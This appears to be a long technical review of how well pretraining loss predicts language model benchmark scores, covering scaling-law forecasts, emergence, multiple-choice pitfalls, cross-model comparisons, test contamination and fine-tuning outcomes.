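The score for guessing is b, the ceiling is b + a, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and s sets the steepness.

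Suppose a developer has trained three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and plans a fourth with 2,000. The small models have losses of 3.40, 2.92 and 2.58. Subtracting a floor of 1.8 leaves excess losses of 1.60, 1.12 and 0.78, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes 30% of the excess. The planned model has 20 (10^1.3) times the computing power of the third model. Its excess should therefore be 0.78 × 0.7^1.3, or 0.49, and its loss 1.8 + 0.49, or 2.29.

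On a test with four options per question, the small models score 35.0%, 41.2% and 47.6%. The exponential curve fits these scores with ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1. At a loss of 2.29, it predicts an error rate of 0.75 − 3 × 0.101 = 0.447, or an accuracy of 55.3%. A sigmoid with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, s = 1.26 and L₀ = 1.91 fits the small models almost equally well but gives a different forecast.

| Computing power | Loss | Accuracy, exponential | Accuracy, sigmoid |
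|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 2.92 | 41.2% | 41.4% |
| 100 | 2.58 | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| 2,000 (planned) | 2.29 | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| 200,000 | 2.04 | 64.0% | 59.4% |

The two curves differ by at most a quarter of a point on the small models, by 1.7 points on the planned model, and by 4.6 points on a model 100 times larger than that. Real scores are noisy, so the developer could not tell from the small models which curve was right. An error in the first step, forecasting the loss, adds to this uncertainty. If the true loss were 0.05 nats higher than forecast, the exponential curve would predict an accuracy about 1.5 points lower.

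### Forecasts for large models

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The report's chart shows the final loss very close to the curve, but the report doesn't give a numerical error.

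OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test that involves writing short Python functions, and here it skipped the loss step. It let each model attempt each problem many times and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. It then fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose the left side is 3.0 for one small model and 2.0 for another with 100 times the computing power. These values correspond to typical pass rates of 5% and 14%. Increasing the second model's computing power by a factor of 1,000 would multiply the left side by (2/3)^1.5, or 0.54, which gives 1.09 and a typical pass rate of 34%.

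The small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it shows, and almost as accurate for the others except the easiest. GPT-4 did worse than expected on that group.

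This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm of that rate is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. The forecasts were therefore about an ability that the small models already had to some degree. The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, where simple extrapolation would have failed. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

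Gadre and colleagues published the numerical errors that OpenAI left out. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Some of these models were overtrained, meaning that they had far more training text than is optimal for their computing power. Developers do this because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. To cover such models, the team added the number of tokens per parameter, M, to the scaling law:

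L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

This follows from the Chinchilla formula if the exponents for size and data are equal. For a given amount of computing power, a higher M means a smaller model, which raises the first term in the brackets, and more text, which lowers the second. On a chart of excess loss against computing power with logarithmic axes, each value of M gives a straight line, and the lines are parallel.

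The team fitted this formula to five small runs and used it to predict the losses of two models that needed about 300 times as much computing power. One had 6.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and the other had 1.4 billion parameters and 640 tokens per parameter. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss. To forecast the models' average error rate on 17 tests, the team added a run with 1.4 billion parameters to the fit, which reduced the gap in computing power to about a factor of 20. For models trained on RedPajama, a public text collection, the forecast was off by 0.05% for the larger model and 3.6% for the smaller one. These are percentages of the error rate, so if a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a 3.6% error is 1.4 percentage points.

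The 0.05% error was partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.9% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on another collection. The forecast also depended heavily on the largest run in the fit, and when the team left that run out, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Forecasting scores therefore required much larger trial runs than forecasting loss, about 1,000 GPU hours compared with 100.

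*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast benchmark scores for its Llama 3 models from the loss on the correct answers to the test, rather than the loss on general text. The team first used small models to relate this answer loss to computing power, then fitted a sigmoid from answer loss to accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The second fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used more computing power than the small models, so the sigmoid did not have to be extrapolated as far. But the Llama 2 models had been trained on different text with a different tokenizer, so the method assumes that the curve from answer loss to accuracy is roughly the same for both generations. Experiments by Brandfonbrener's team support that assumption, since accuracy followed roughly one curve for six training collections.

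Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied a similar method to individual tests. They trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1% of the computing power used for their two target models. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter one trained on 5 trillion. For each test, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the answer loss and used a sigmoid to convert answer loss to accuracy. The forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four of the eight tests. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points.

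| Forecast | Extra computing power of the target | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000 times | Small on the chart, no figure |
| GPT-4's pass rate on selected HumanEval problems | 1,000 times | Small on the chart, no figure |
| Loss, Gadre and colleagues | 300 times | 0.7% |
| Average error rate on 17 tests, Gadre and colleagues | 20 times | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Accuracy on four tests, Bhagia and colleagues | 100 times | Up to 2 points |
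| Accuracy on four other tests, Bhagia and colleagues | 100 times | 6.9 points on average |

An error of 6.9 points is almost as large as Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher on MMLU. A developer could not have known from such an inaccurate forecast whether Chinchilla would be clearly better.

### Is the loss step necessary?

One argument for predicting loss first, and then scores from loss, is that developers can combine more data, because models of different sizes tend to fall on one curve when scores are plotted against loss but not against computing power. The argument against it is that any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted scores.

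The evidence is mixed on whether two-step forecasts beat direct ones. Bhagia and colleagues found that their two-step method did better than fitting accuracy directly to model size and training data. In experiments by Brandfonbrener's team, a simple curve based on computing power sometimes did about as well as the loss-based methods. OpenAI's direct forecast for HumanEval worked, but it predicted the average log pass rate, which is itself a kind of loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of writing a working program, so it changes gradually even where the number of solved problems would jump. What researchers measure on the small models may therefore matter more than whether the forecast has one step or two.

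### Averages and individual tests

Gadre's team predicted averages across tests much more accurately than results on individual tests. The table shows the prediction errors for its 6.9-billion-parameter models, again as a percentage of the true error rate. LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
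|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

If a model trained on C4 got 35% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 79.6% would put the forecast off by 28 percentage points. An error this large is surprising because HellaSwag scores had a correlation of −0.994 with loss in the experiments by Du's team. But that correlation was measured on models that had already been trained, including some that used far more computing power than the small models in Gadre's fit, and a curve that closely fits a whole range of models can still be impossible to work out from the weakest ones.

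Averages are easier to forecast partly because individual scores are noisy. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but fluctuated between checkpoints in every category of test except translation. Many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late in training. The average change between neighbouring checkpoints over the last fifth of training did not consistently decrease with model size.

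For the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points over that last fifth, while the average over all categories had one of only 0.6. This is about what one would expect if the categories fluctuated independently, because a rise in one would often cancel a fall in another. Some of the 2.9 points may be steady improvement rather than noise. Still, a forecast for one checkpoint on one test can easily miss by a few points even when the curve behind it is exactly right. Bhagia and colleagues likewise found that their errors were often largest on tests with noisy scores.

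Developers can reduce this noise by averaging the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints. In the experiments by Nishida and colleagues, this lowered the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points and raised the score from 47.7% to 48.3%.

Noise can't explain errors as large as those on HellaSwag, however. Those must come mainly from the shape of the curve.

### Emergence and all-or-nothing scores

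Scores are hardest to forecast when they stay near chance for all the small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes many tasks on which only models above a certain size did better than guessing. If abilities develop this way, experiments on small models cannot show what a large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.8^10, or 11%. At 0.95 per token, it is 60%.

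| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability of a perfect ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but its score remains near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. On a test with only 100 questions, a model with a probability of 0.50 per token would most likely get none right, so it would score the same as a model with no ability. A score that gives credit for each correct token would show the improvement much earlier.

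If the answer has ℓ tokens, the error rate is 1 − perplexity^(−ℓ), where the perplexity is measured on the answer itself. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their exponential curve, with ε = k = 1 and γ = ℓ. A developer could therefore forecast the probability per token, which changes smoothly, and calculate the score from it. But a small error in the forecast probability can become a larger error in the score. For a 10-token answer, if the forecast is 0.95 per token and the true probability is 0.94, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 54%. For a 100-token answer, raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the score from 0.6% to 37%.

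The calculation also assumes that only one wording is acceptable and that every token is equally hard. In a maths problem, most tokens of the solution may be easy once the model has found the right approach, so success can depend on a single difficult step.

The argument shows that a score can jump without an abrupt change in the model, but not that every jump arises this way. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found on exam and maths questions also appeared when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work from 2025 in which some breakthroughs remained after a change of measure. The choice of measure may therefore explain the jumps on some tests but not on others.

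All-or-nothing scores are sometimes appropriate. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For users, the ability to produce a correct number or program really does appear quickly, even if the model has been improving gradually. Forecasting depends more on whether small models show a measurable sign of the ability before the score begins to rise.

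### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores are no easier to forecast from loss, even though the model only has to choose one of a few short answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong options.

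If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If more than 0.4 goes to one wrong option instead, the model answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

A model can start getting a multiple-choice question wrong even as it improves. The four options usually hold only a small share of the probability the model assigns to everything it might write next, so all four can become more likely as it learns what kind of answer to expect. If a wrong option's probability rises enough, it can become more likely than the correct one.

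| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Loss on the correct option | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Correct option's share of all four | 50% | 35% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer four times more probability than the smaller one does, so a forecast based on answer loss would predict improvement. But the probability of the wrong answer has increased even more, perhaps because that answer is a common misconception.

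To find out how much this matters, the team tested five families of openly available models, including Pythia and OLMo, on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the compute used to train a model and the model's result. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. This fell to about 40% of questions when the team used the correct option's share of the four options' total probability, and lower still when they used accuracy, which records only whether the model was right.

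The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true answer, did not solve the problem. It changes smoothly, but it still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Replacing an all-or-nothing score with a gradual one may therefore be enough for written answers but not for multiple choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that averaging over many questions does not remove the effect. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to the correct option, so the gains and losses may not cancel. A fitted curve can still account for the influence of the wrong options if that influence changes regularly with scale. This could explain why Gadre's team obtained accurate averages and Brandfonbrener's team found a single curve relating answer loss to accuracy. However, the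 influence may change differently beyond the range of the small models, where the developer has no data.

A more complete forecast would predict the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computing power increases, which gives some hope for this approach. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several powers of ten, and the team did not test such forecasts.

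### How often a smooth curve appears

Gadre's team chose its 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to all 46. They plotted scores against loss after applying the exponential transformation and sorted the tests by the shape of the result:

- On 18 tests (39%), scores followed the predicted line closely.
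- On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in a way that a sigmoid described better.

The 39% figure depends on judgement because the paper gives no numerical limit for a close fit. The paper also counts sudden rises as failures, although a forecaster might handle some of them with a sigmoid. Most of the models were small, so they may all have scored at chance on some of the tests that showed no trend. The figure is best read as the share of tests on which one standard curve works for small models, and loss may still be related to ability on the other 61%.

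The relationship between loss and score on the same test can also vary between experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the results of Gadre's team with those from DataDecide on ten tests that both used, measuring all losses on C4. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first set of experiments and followed a clean curve in the second. The two teams had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend was visible in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

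The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. When the team measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it measured loss on program code, the C4 models did better at equal loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the text reversed which training set looked better. A forecast made with one combination of training text, validation text and test format therefore may not apply to another.

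Lourie, Hu and Cho say that they are criticizing current practice and that better techniques might make these forecasts reliable. They recommend that developers check the fit on their own models before relying on it. This check can detect when small models show no trend on a benchmark, but not when the curve changes shape beyond the range of the models checked.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) illustrates that last problem. It extrapolated ARC-Challenge accuracy along the training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. An exponential curve based on loss had a typical error of 13 percentage points, and a sigmoid based on loss had a typical error of 7. Replacing loss with a different measure of the model's predictions reduced the error to 2 points. One test on one model doesn't establish that the new measure is generally better. But accuracy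 should have been easy to forecast from loss in this test, because the model's size and design stayed the same throughout the run.

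## Comparisons across publicly released models

A developer can forecast a planned model's scores by training small models on the same text. People who compare finished models from different developers can't do this, and often they don't know what the training text was. Several studies of released models have nevertheless found a strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores, even though the relationship between loss and ability depends on the training data. The cause of this correlation is less clear, because larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything.

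### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 publicly released base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models such as Llama, Falcon and Qwen, and the others specialised in code or mathematics. For each group of benchmarks, the researchers measured every model's loss, in bits per character, on text from the same subject area. They used the newest text available in late 2023 so that the models were less likely to have seen it, and gave all models the same context length.

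| Area | Text used to measure loss | Benchmarks | Correlation, average score | Correlation, single benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | −0.881 to −0.951 |
| Programming | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | −0.903 to −0.946 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | −0.899 to −0.933 |

When the team averaged over all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. About 3 million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

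The correlation was much weaker when the text used to measure loss didn't match the skill being tested, as when the team compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, it strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when the team replaced web pages with textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. Part of this improvement could be luck, because the team tried textbooks to explain a relatively weak result. When the models solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

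### A replication on models of 2026

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) repeated the comparison with 80 base models of up to 36 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It used 7,000 samples of text from July 2026 in 14 categories. The rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and loss on scientific papers and code was −0.884, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783. When loss was measured on all 14 categories, the correlation was −0.871.

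The choice of text can still reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the published compression rates of two models of similar size, converted to bits per byte.

| Text | Llama 2, 7B (2023) | Qwen3, 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| English encyclopedia articles | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| C++ code | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Someone who measured loss only on news would conclude that the older model was better. Tan and colleagues found that this pattern is general. After they removed the trend that all kinds of text share, models with unusually low loss on scientific papers also tended to have unusually low loss on code (a correlation of 0.84). Loss on news was similarly correlated with loss on fiction (0.81), but not with loss on code (−0.02).

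### A few factors behind most scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared models by their benchmark scores rather than their loss, but their results help to explain why loss correlates with so many benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises maths and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

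Within a family, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the first factor S rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training computing power C:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. Within a family, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to S, but that amount is larger for some families than for others.

If all families share the same few factors, scores on standard benchmarks should predict scores on harder tests. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. They fitted sigmoid curves to the weaker models (47 of the 77 in the standard setup) and predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than they could from computing power. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 models released after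 that. They report that the forecasts held up, including for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They also successfully predicted GPT-4's results on tests that require many actions in a row, but that check covered very few models.

These findings make the correlations between loss and single benchmarks less impressive. If the first factor accounts for 80% of the variation on a typical benchmark, a quantity that tracked this factor perfectly and contained no other information would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with that benchmark. Huang and colleagues found correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in magnitude for single benchmarks. Much of the correlation between loss and a mathematics score may therefore reflect the model's general ability.

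### How much model size explains

Model size is an obvious rival to loss as a predictor of scores. Tan and colleagues fitted this curve to the losses of their 80 models, where P is the number of parameters in billions:

bits per byte ≈ 0.256 × P^(−0.29) + 0.426

Model size accounted for 91.5% of the differences in loss. The correlation between loss and MMLU is not adjusted for size, so it could arise largely because bigger models have both lower loss and higher MMLU scores.

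Across the 19 general-purpose models for which Huang and colleagues published scores, the average score on the five knowledge benchmarks has a correlation of −0.935 with loss. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters, calculated from their tables, is 0.93. Parameter count would therefore have predicted the scores about as well as loss did.

Loss still correlates with score after adjustment for size, at about −0.6. With only 19 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8, and models from the same developer are not independent evidence.

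Loss is least informative about models with similar scores. The correlation between loss and average score is −0.81 among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, but only −0.31 among the six largest models. Those six have average scores between 61.0% and 63.2%, a range hardly wider than the straight line's typical error of 1.9 points, so loss cannot reliably rank them.

Release date confounds these comparisons, as size does. Developers have improved their data, network designs and training methods at the same time, so two abilities can rise together across generations of models even if neither depends on the other. Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these changes, because no one varied them independently.

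### Using the correlations to choose training text

Acting on a correlation is one way to check whether it reflects more than general progress. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the losses of 90 released models on text from tens of thousands of web domains. Better models have lower loss on most text, so they looked for the domains where the models' ranking by loss most closely matched their ranking on a benchmark.

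For each pair of models, the paper counted how many places the one with the higher benchmark score ranked above the other in predicting the domain's text. The count was negative if that model ranked below, and the domain's score was the sum over all pairs. Suppose models A, B and C finish in that order on a benchmark. If they also finish in that order on one domain, the pairs AB, BC and AC contribute 1, 1 and 2, a total of 4. If the order on another domain is B, A, C, the same pairs contribute −1, 2 and 1, a total of 2. The first domain is then the better candidate for training text.

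The team selected the domains with the highest totals and trained a simple classifier to recognise similar pages. The team then trained models with 160 million parameters on the selected text. These models did better on all eight benchmarks than models trained on text chosen by DSIR, an earlier automatic method. They matched models trained with the best filter from previous work, which people had designed by hand. The team later ran a preregistered experiment with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks. The new method beat the hand-designed filter on the basic collection of web text, and the two methods were close on a collection that others had already filtered heavily.

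This selection would be unlikely to work so well if the correlations reflected only that some models are better overall, so the differences between domains must contain useful information about training data. Loss on a given domain doesn't necessarily measure a particular skill, though, since the method could also succeed by finding text that is good for training in general.

### The averaging problem

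Thrush and colleagues assume that a benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of losses that gives some domains more weight than others. The same reasoning applies within a single text, where most tokens reveal little about any one skill. Two models can therefore have the same average loss even if one is much better at predicting the few tokens that require reasoning.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replace the plain average with a weighted one:

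C = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of characters in the text and wᵢ is the weight of token i. A small language model assigns the weights based on the text. A sigmoid then converts C into a predicted benchmark score. Training alternates between fitting the sigmoid and adjusting the weights until the predictions match the scores of released models as closely as possible.

The team used more than 50 models, both base models and chat versions. They fitted the weights mainly on smaller models and tested the predictions on larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The text consisted of 550 examples based on the benchmarks themselves. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench.

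| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error about three- to fivefold on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. In one BBH puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the method gave the most weight to tokens that a model can predict only by working through the puzzle.

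Loss on the correct answers did worst on all six benchmarks. Earlier experiments had suggested that this measure might largely remove the effect of training data, but Ge and colleagues think it is still sensitive to the data when models come from different developers.

Because the team fits the weights to benchmark scores, the weighted loss partly restates those scores. It can help predict a new model's MMLU score, but it gives no independent evidence that a high MMLU score means anything. A new benchmark requires new weights, which can only be fitted using scores from models already tested on it.

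A simpler way to separate tokens is by their position in a document. Averages over short passages can't show how well a model uses text from many pages earlier. Tan and colleagues measured the losses of 54 models at each position in scientific papers, up to 32 kilobytes. Between the first and second kilobyte, the loss of RWKV7, a recurrent network with 7.2 billion parameters, was 0.005 bits per byte lower than Qwen3-8B's. Between 16 and 32 kilobytes, it was 0.029 higher. A comparison on short passages would thus favour RWKV7, although it predicts text late in long documents less well. The team did not test whether loss at late positions predicts scores on tasks with long documents.

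### Models trained for the tests

Training on material that resembles a benchmark can also raise a model's score without a corresponding fall in loss. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by the developer DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but left TriviaQA scores unchanged.

Their own results show how large such effects may be. In their main comparison, they gave each model the MMLU questions without the answer options and counted the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer. They also tried the usual format, in which the prompt includes all the options.

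| | Llama 1, 65B | Qwen, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web pages, bits per character | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| MMLU without visible options | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| MMLU in the usual format | 63.6% | 77.4% |

The two models have the same loss, but the gap between their scores grows from 3 points to 14 in the usual format. The correlation with loss across all models was also much weaker in that format. The team suspects that some models had been trained on multiple-choice questions. But using the options well is also a real skill, and a model might learn it from ordinary text. Tan and colleagues showed models the options and still found a strong correlation. This may be because more developers now train their models on such questions, but Tan and colleagues did not investigate that.

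Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data. To detect this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each test question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were unusually high, the training data had probably included the question. The Qwen models stood out on this check for GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder problems. On GSM8K, Qwen-72B scored 72.6%, while two other models with almost the same loss on mathematics papers scored 46.2% and 48.3%. The team left the Qwen models out of its mathematics correlations, so the correlation of −0.953 applies only to the models that passed this check.

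The check does not catch every case. DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters had about the same average programming score as CodeLlama with 34 billion (46.6% and 46.5%), even though its loss was higher (0.262 bits per character against 0.226). The team suspected that DeepSeek-Coder had been trained on private material similar to the tests but could not verify it.

Unlike the earlier study, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relationship between loss and average score on the same three programming benchmarks for several newer code models. The paper suggests that some models had seen instruction data in pretraining, while others lost points because they wrote answers in the wrong format. On one test, for example, the scoring program could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers.

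To fix this, they gave every model the same brief training on 4,995 examples in the tests' format, which reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers to one. They also added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. Loss then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. In this logarithmic relationship, each equal reduction in loss multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains in percentage points grow as loss falls. A short stretch of the curve would look like the straight line in the earlier study.

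The fit was worse for individual kinds of task, and poor for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues changed both the training and the tests, so it is unclear how much each change helped restore the correlation. They observed that the extra training moved weak models with format problems and some suspiciously strong models closer to the common curve. Loss may therefore predict how models compare after the same extra training better than it predicts the scores their developers publish.

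## Whether pretraining loss predicts results after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Code models again performed as expected from their losses after brief extra training that was the same for every model. Commercial post-training is much longer and varies by developer. A base model's loss is useful for choosing among finished models only if it also indicates how well the model responds to this later training.

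### Equal loss, unequal results after fine-tuning

Pretraining loss may not predict results after fine-tuning. Two early papers, *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) and *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), found that models with similar pretraining losses can perform differently after fine-tuning. Liu's team attributed the difference to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

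Two models with the same pretraining loss may differ in how much they forget during fine-tuning. Suppose both have a loss of 2.0, but moving a certain parameter by d raises the first model's loss by d² and the second's by 100d². A shift of 0.1 then raises the first model's loss to 2.01 and the second's to 3.0. Because fine-tuning has to change the parameters, the first model can plausibly learn a new task with less damage to what it already knows.

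A model with a lower pretraining loss can even perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer pretraining, which normally lowers the loss, can make models harder to fine-tune.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how often perplexity correctly predicts which of two models of the same size will perform better after fine-tuning. They took a model with 1 billion parameters and trained it further on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the mixture of text, how it was filtered, or the training task. The tasks were ordinary next-token prediction, span corruption (in which the model fills in short missing stretches of text), and several combinations of the two.

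The team then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and compared all 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before fine-tuning, correctly predicted which variant in a pair did better afterwards, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common-sense questions | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
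| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with retrieved documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

In about two thirds of pairs, the model with the worse next-token perplexity did better after fine-tuning. The mix of training tasks probably explains much of this. A model that spent part of its training filling in gaps has had less practice at next-token prediction, so its perplexity is worse. If filling in gaps also prepares a model well for fine-tuning, choosing by perplexity will systematically pick the wrong model. The result is therefore a reason not to compare models with different training tasks by their next-token loss. It has less bearing on the usual case, in which every model learned only to predict the next token. Zeng and colleagues note that perplexity tracks fine-tuned performance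 well when models differ in size.

Even a classifier that combined five such measures chose wrongly in about a quarter of pairs. Predictions were more accurate for pairs whose fine-tuned scores were far apart.

### A training setting that loss gets wrong

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar mismatch with ordinary next-token training. They varied only weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

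new parameter = updated parameter − γλ × old parameter

Here γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With γ = 0.001 and the common default of λ = 0.1, each step shrinks every parameter by 0.01%, and the rest of the update has to restore whatever the model needs to keep.

(The team applied the shrinkage after the ordinary update, which makes almost no difference to the amount.) The team pretrained several versions of each of five models, using different values of λ, and fine-tuned each version on twelve tasks, six of which required written reasoning. The table gives the value of λ that led to the lowest pretraining loss and the value that led to the best average score on the six reasoning tasks.

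| Design and size | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

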